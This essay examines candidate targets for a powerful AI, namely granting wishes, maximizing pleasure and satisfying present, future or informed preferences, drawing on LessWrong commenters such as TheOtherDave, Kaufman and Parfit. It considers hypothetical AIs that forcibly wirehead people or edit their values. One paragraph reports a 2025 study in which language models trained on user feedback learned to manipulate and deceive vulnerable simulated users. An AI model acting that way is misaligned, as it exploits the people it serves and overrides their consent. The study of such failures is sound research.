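TheOtherDave never set out what an AI should aim for, so readers have to infer his views from a few comments about wishes, changes in himself, and whether an AI could work out what people would want if they knew more.

### Wishes and unstable preferences

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, imagined a device that resets time until whatever its user has specified comes true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all the criteria by which the wisher judges outcomes. He later explained that he expected a superintelligent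 AI to fully understand those criteria, and that the hard part would be getting it to care about them.

One commenter replied that a genie could have quite different values, as long as it gave people what they would give themselves if they had its powers. Somebody, probably TheOtherDave, answered that this was far from safe: "I am not guaranteed to only give myself things that are safe." The other commenter saw no problem with people getting the danger they want, since some enjoy it and climb mountains for fun. Anyone who cares about safety, the commenter added, will wish for that too.

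Years later, another commenter suggested that wishing would be fine for a person whose preferences were coherent, stable and self-consistent. People's preferences often aren't. For example, an alcoholic may throw away a bottle of wine because they know they will want to drink it tomorrow. The commenter asked whether this was what had worried TheOtherDave. In a reply that this time carries his name, he agreed "absolutely" about the condition and said his own preferences' failure to meet it was probably what had concerned him.

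Another comment under the post suggests that this matters less than it seems. Suppose a genie must choose between giving someone 200 years of life with a 20 percent chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21 percent chance. It may well guess wrong, but the person would hardly mind, because they barely have a preference. They would mind very much if the genie made them immortal by turning them into a fungal colony, but that mistake is easy to avoid. This argument works when people are nearly indifferent, but the alcoholic badly wants the wine at one time and badly wants to be rid of it at another, so a genie that satisfies the wrong desire could ruin their life.

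### Why peppers are different from malaria

TheOtherDave didn't mind some changes in himself, such as his new taste for peppers, which left him feeling like the same person. If he turned out to be a computer reconstruction of a dead man, he said, he wouldn't care if the dead man had thought less of a certain television series than he did. But he refused outright to be edited into valuing nothing more than pleasure.

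The two attitudes are compatible, because he could believe that he would still be the same person after the surgery and also think he should refuse it for the sake of the people his work protects.

Preferences also differ in whether they apply only while the person holds them. A man who dislikes peppers wants to avoid them only for as long as he dislikes them, so if he starts to enjoy them, he hasn't lost anything he wanted. But someone who wants fewer people to die of malaria wants this to happen even if they stop caring about it. TheOtherDave didn't draw this distinction, but it fits both comments, and it matters for an AI that can change what people want.

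### Maximizing pleasure

An AI that maximized pleasure would wirehead everyone it could, including people who refused. Muehlhauser argued against this goal in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. The programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman took it more seriously in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012). He imagined a society where people normally save for fifteen years and plug in at 30, but a few holdouts refuse. If happiness is all that matters, decades of bliss would outweigh the holdouts' objections and everyone else's distress, so the government might be obliged to wire up the holdouts by force, a conclusion Kaufman found repellent.

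A hedonist can answer that repulsion is a poor guide here. Kaufman described a small child who points at a hot coal and says "Want! Want!" Nobody hands it over, because what matters is how the child will feel. On the hedonist's account, preferences matter only because they usually point towards good experiences. A man's life is no better if his wish comes true on the other side of the world and he never hears about it. Someone who refuses the wire therefore makes the opposite mistake to the child's, turning down something they would love. Kaufman leaned slightly towards this view. Neither happiness nor preferences matched all his intuitions, but happiness came closer, and he thought his intuitions might be wrong where it didn't match.

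This is a good answer to someone who refuses because they have misjudged how the wire would feel, but a worse one to the woman in the earlier example who raises money for malaria nets. She knows the wire would be wonderful and refuses for the sake of other people. A hedonist who counts everyone's suffering might well agree with her.

A powerful AI could take that reason away by ending malaria first and wireheading her afterwards. TheOtherDave had said that he ought to wirehead if he could do nothing to advance anything he valued more than pleasure, so he might not object. But the AI would also wirehead the man who wants to build his own boat, and people who don't want to be wireheads. Since they aren't wrong about how anything will feel, the hedonist can call them mistaken only by assuming that nothing except experience matters, which they deny.

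### Satisfying present preferences

An AI that satisfied people's present preferences would leave the woman unwired and help her buy nets. It would also refuse to edit her, because it would judge the edit by what she wants now, and she would buy fewer nets after it. Of the four targets, this one is closest to how TheOtherDave made his own decision about the surgery.

But that rule was for an adult deciding about himself. An AI that applied it to everyone would hand over the hot coal. Kaufman also described visiting a society where pregnant women drink heavily and dismiss his warnings because "the baby doesn't care." An early fetus has no preferences, so an AI that counted only present preferences would have no reason to object for the child's sake, even though the child will live with the damage.

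Present preferences also developed among a limited range of options. One commenter under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* pointed out that taste used to lead people to healthy food, but stopped doing so once manufacturers could search through far more recipes. An AI could search through more possibilities than any food company, and might find things that people want intensely but that lack whatever made such things worth wanting before.

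Someone like TheOtherDave may also have no single set of present preferences to satisfy. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are an inadequate representation of human values. They propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Such an assistant wouldn't have to calculate whether the woman's nets were worth more to her than bliss, because it could be forbidden to put wires in people's heads without their consent. That rule would protect people who refuse the wires, but it wouldn't help anyone who asks the assistant whether to accept them.

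### Satisfying whatever preferences people end up with

Counting future preferences handles the case of the fetus, but it brings back the problem of forced wireheading. Kaufman noticed that someone wireheaded against their will might afterwards want the stimulation never to stop, and want this even more strongly than they had wanted to avoid it. An AI judged by the preferences people end up with can therefore override their refusal and justify doing so by their later approval.

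A commenter replying to Kaufman pointed out that an AI satisfying desires could modify people to want whatever is already true, without even giving them pleasure. Suppose the woman values her nets at 120. The AI could buy them, or it could edit her to want, with a strength of 1,000, exactly as many cases of malaria as there already are. The edit achieves nothing by the preferences she had before it, but by her new preferences it scores 1,000, compared with 120 for buying the nets.

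Another commenter answered with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to improve your life by addicting you to a drug that gives no high and only makes you want it badly, and by giving you a lifetime supply so you can satisfy this desire whenever it arises. You would satisfy many more desires than before, but it is hard to believe that your life would be better. Parfit's explanation was that people also have global preferences about their lives as a whole, including which desires to have. Most people would prefer not to become addicts, even with a lifetime supply.

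The commenter's opponent argued that if the addiction does *x* units of harm and each dose does *y* units of good, then more than *x*/*y* doses should make the addiction worthwhile. With 100 units of harm and 1 unit of good per dose, the good would exceed the harm on day 101 for an addict taking one dose a day.

The reply was that an unwanted desire works more like a debt. Creating a desire of strength *d* costs the person *d*, and satisfying it completely can only pay this back:

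−*d* + *d* = 0

The addict gains nothing overall, however many doses they take. The same reasoning explains why people are glad when torture stops but don't want to be tortured just to have their wish for it to stop granted. This reasoning can't apply to every desire, though, or an ordinary life full of satisfied desires would also be worth nothing. The commenter therefore applied it only to desires that violate someone's global preferences.

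A thorough AI would edit the global preferences too, and then the addict would be delighted to be an addict. The commenter replied that creating such a person is always bad, however satisfied they are. That may be right, but it is a separate moral rule that can't be derived from the preferences the person ends up with. TheOtherDave's approach needs no extra rule, because he judged the surgery by what he wanted before it. Hedonism also handles Parfit's drug easily, since the drug gives no pleasure and so has no value.

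The same commenter suggested that an AI could count the future preferences that people will have anyway and ignore those it would create itself. The child of a heavy drinker will exist and have preferences whether or not the mother drinks, whereas the contented wirehead will exist only if somebody forces the wire on the person who refused. But a very powerful AI would affect nearly everything people come to want, including through the schools it ran and the advice it gave, so people would have few preferences that they would have had anyway.

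This kind of problem can appear even in a system that isn't very powerful or designed to change anyone, because training it to win people's approval can teach it to manipulate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the rest normally. The experiment measured approval in conversations, which is much less than a lasting change in someone's values.

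### Satisfying what people would want if informed

The remaining target is volition, what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this for humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he describes an AI that would do what existing people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act only to the extent that most people would want the same things under those conditions.

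The hot coal is an easy case for this target, since a child who understood burns wouldn't want it. If the malaria charity were a fraud, the AI would take into account that the woman wouldn't want to give up a year of bliss for it. If the charity were genuine and she still preferred the nets after considering everything, the AI would respect her refusal. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much stronger evidence to do something to people that they can't understand than to stop them from doing something they would regret. That caution would favor people who refuse the wire.

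A comment probably written by TheOtherDave gives some support to relying on informed judgment. The discussion doesn't show names, but another participant mentions that he made a good point in it. The commenter imagined a thirty-year spaceship voyage for which either the travelers choose all the food now, with no time to research nutrition, or an expert chooses it without asking them. He thought people should use whichever process is more reliable, even if the less reliable one is their own brain. His opponent said he would trust the expert about nutrition, but that people who fully understood the human body would mostly agree about food, while there was no reason to expect them to agree about values.

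The opponent's objection identified a real weakness in the argument. An expert can know better than a traveler which foods prevent scurvy, but an AI can know better than the woman whether she should prefer nets to bliss only if that question has a correct answer, and the answer may depend on how the AI informs her. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) leaned towards satisfying idealized preferences but admitted that there are several ways to idealize them, which may lead to very different results. The order in which people hear the same arguments can also change their conclusions.

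With wireheading, it isn't clear what counts as information. Someone who has never had the wire is missing a fact about how it feels. If the AI tells them that it is a thousand times better than any other pleasure, they will probably still refuse, as one LessWrong commenter predicted, because they already assumed something like that. They may accept if the AI has them imagine the experience so vividly that they crave it, but then the AI has done much the same thing as the surgeon who edits people's values.

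A commenter who calls himself Dave, almost certainly TheOtherDave, described himself as an uneasy alliance of parts, with different coalitions in charge at different times. A coalition avoided openly going back on earlier promises, because that would damage its credibility, but it often failed to keep them. He doubted that this alliance would survive if one part had the chance to put its values into effect worldwide. People had worried that extrapolating humanity's volition would mean including the values of jerks, and he replied that some parts of Dave were jerks too. An AI could leave those parts out, but he thought what remained would be too simple to count as a human being.

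Tomasik also compared the brain to an electorate, in which some groups of neurons outvote others, and thought a hedonist could use this comparison against people who defend preferences. When someone refuses a kick in the knee that would earn them a day at an amusement park, the parts of the brain that would have loved the rides have been outvoted, but perhaps they still deserve some weight. A hedonist could say the same about someone who refuses the wire. Tomasik's own intuition was that nobody should force the kick on a person who refuses it, partly because people may judge what they really want better than outsiders can.

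If the woman is a coalition too, the part of her that wants bliss has lost to the part that cares about malaria. More information might strengthen either one. The AI could find out what each part would prefer under any conditions, but it would still have to choose the conditions. It can't ask her to choose them without first deciding which part of her should answer.
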